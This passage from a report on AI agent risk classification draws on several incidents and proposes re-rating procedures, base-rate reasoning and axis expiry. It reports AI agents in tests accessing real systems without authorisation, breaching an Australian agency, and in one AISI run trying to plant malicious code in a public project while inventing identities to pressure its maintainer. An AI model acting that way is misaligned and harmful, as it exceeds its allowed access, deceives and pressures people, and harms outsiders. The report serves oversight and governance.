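The breach also shows a weakness in how the invoice agent's company defines blast radius, because its loss estimate counts only the company's own money. If the agent got web access to look up suppliers' tax numbers, the estimate would stay at 160,000 euros even though the agent might now damage a supplier's website. The company can cover harm to outsiders without adding a row, but it has to include that harm in the axis's definition.

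The control axis would have given the clearest warning if it had been rated by how long people take to notice a fault. After a review of billions of runs, OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August, nearly eight weeks after it happened. It emailed the Australian agency 29 days later, on 10 September. The agency's staff didn't see the email until the next day, and their own systems hadn't detected the intrusion.

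Other incidents had similar delays. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most of the 19 incidents OpenAI had disclosed by mid-October took place in May or June, and that the company found or disclosed them months later. OpenAI has since blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation, which reduces their reach, and extended its monitoring to all evaluation traffic, which should help it notice incidents sooner.

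### An accurate permission and an outdated judgement

Better checks on what the models could actually reach wouldn't have helped in the third case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) contrasts the company's own accidental connection with a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which had given the models internet access on purpose.

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a security exercise with seven models in July 2026. In ten runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

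AISI knew exactly what access it had granted, so its privilege rating was accurate. But it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models, and it admits that it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced. A rule requiring a new rating for every new model would have given AISI a reason to reconsider, although an assessor could still have reached the same conclusion.

Unusually, this incident comes with a count of the runs that had no unauthorised action. Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 involved unauthorised action (21%), compared with one of 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (3%) and none of the 44 runs with the other five models. All the models had the same permission, so the choice of model seems to have mattered a lot. The percentages aren't very reliable, though. The nine runs weren't independent, because most of the behaviour came from one sustained line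 of activity and later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. Errors in some of the task instructions also made the exercise look impossible to solve by legitimate means.

### Reading incidents backwards

These three cases could easily produce six new axes. The open connection suggests an axis for isolation and another for how well a model can tell a test from reality. The Medicare breach suggests one for persistence after a refusal and one for exposure of outsiders. The AISI tests suggest one for deception and one for cooperation between agents. Anyone who already knew the outcome would have given each a high rating.

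A fairer way to test the proposed axis is to hide the outcome of the incident. The company could describe the agent involved using only what people knew the day before, mix that description with descriptions of ten agents that caused no trouble, and ask a colleague who hasn't followed the news to rate all eleven on the axis. If the agent from the incident doesn't stand out, the axis wouldn't have helped. Even if it does, the axis still has to pass the usual tests for a new one.

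Even a long list of incidents can't show which axis predicts harm without information on the agents that caused none. Suppose ten of the company's 300 agents cause incidents, and nine of those ten have long-term memory. If 270 of the 300 agents have long-term memory, the incident rate is 3.3% both with and without it. If only 100 have it, the same ten incidents give rates of 9% with it and 0.5% without it.

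Finding the right number to divide by is also difficult. Anthropic's July review found six runs with unauthorised access among 141,006 in which Claude could have reached the internet, or one in 23,501. Its later search found seven among roughly 481 million transcripts, or one in 69 million. The second rate is much lower because that search covered all sorts of other work. An assessor would want to know, among runs with a working connection, the share in which the model attacked something real, and neither figure gives that. OpenAI similarly says its own disclosures describe individual cases and don't reflect how often models misbehave, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*.

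All three incidents also happened in tests or internal evaluations with some of the usual safeguards missing, so they are weak evidence about an agent that pays invoices. According to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, the Australian government has accepted a recommendation to make AI companies report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents. These reports will provide a fuller list of incidents, but they will help with choosing axes only if companies also report how many agents ran without trouble.

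### A procedure for revising

The invoice agent's company could tie new ratings to events and re-rate only the axes that each event affects.

| Event | What to rate again |
|---|---|
| New tool, permission or credential | Privilege, blast radius, reversibility |
| New kind of memory, or longer storage | Persistence |
| New model, including a vendor's update | Autonomy, blast radius and control, after repeating the tests |
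| Change to an approval rule, or approvers who miss a planted error | Autonomy, control |
| Daily payments up by half | Speed, blast radius |
| Checks moved, shortened or skipped for a week | Control |
| Connection to another agent | Blast radius, for both agents |
| Agent reaches anything outside its permitted list | All axes, with the access switched off in the meantime |

Software can detect several of these events by comparing each agent's settings with its record every night. The comparison won't show that a vendor has replaced the model behind the expenses agent, so the contract should require the vendor to give notice.

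If 15 agents change each month and a partial rating takes half an hour, partial ratings take 90 hours a year. The company will miss some changes, so it also needs full reviews, perhaps every year for top-tier agents and every three years for the rest. With 60 agents in the top tier, these reviews add about 163 hours a year. The total is about 253 hours, less than the 350 needed to rate all 300 agents every year.

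For each rating, the company should record the date, the assessor, the model version, the reasons and the version of the classification in use. It should list permitted reach and actual reach separately, with the date of the last test. Arora and colleagues propose a delegation policy that covers an agent's purpose, authority, information, coordination, assurance and evolution, and a separate record of why the task needs an agent rather than something simpler. That record is worth rereading whenever a tier goes up, since a plain payment script might now be the better choice. The company should also log how many days each agent ran and how many actions it took, even when nothing went wrong, because incident reports leave those numbers out.

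After an incident, the company should first check whether an existing axis had the wrong value and, if so, correct it for every agent with the same setup. It needs to consider a new axis or a different combining rule only if all the values were right and the tier was still too low.

To decide whether to remove an axis, the company can recalculate the past year's tiers without it. If no tier changes and nobody chose a safeguard because of the axis, the company can replace it with a yes-or-no question and keep the underlying facts on record in case it needs the axis again. A lack of incidents isn't a good enough reason to remove an axis. If 300 agents run for a year without an incident, the true rate could still be as high as about one per 100 agents a year, at 95% confidence.

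Usually nobody is responsible for removing axes, so each new axis should have an expiry date, such as a year after it is introduced. It should be kept past that date only if someone can name an agent that got different safeguards because of it, or a rare danger that no other question on the form would catch.
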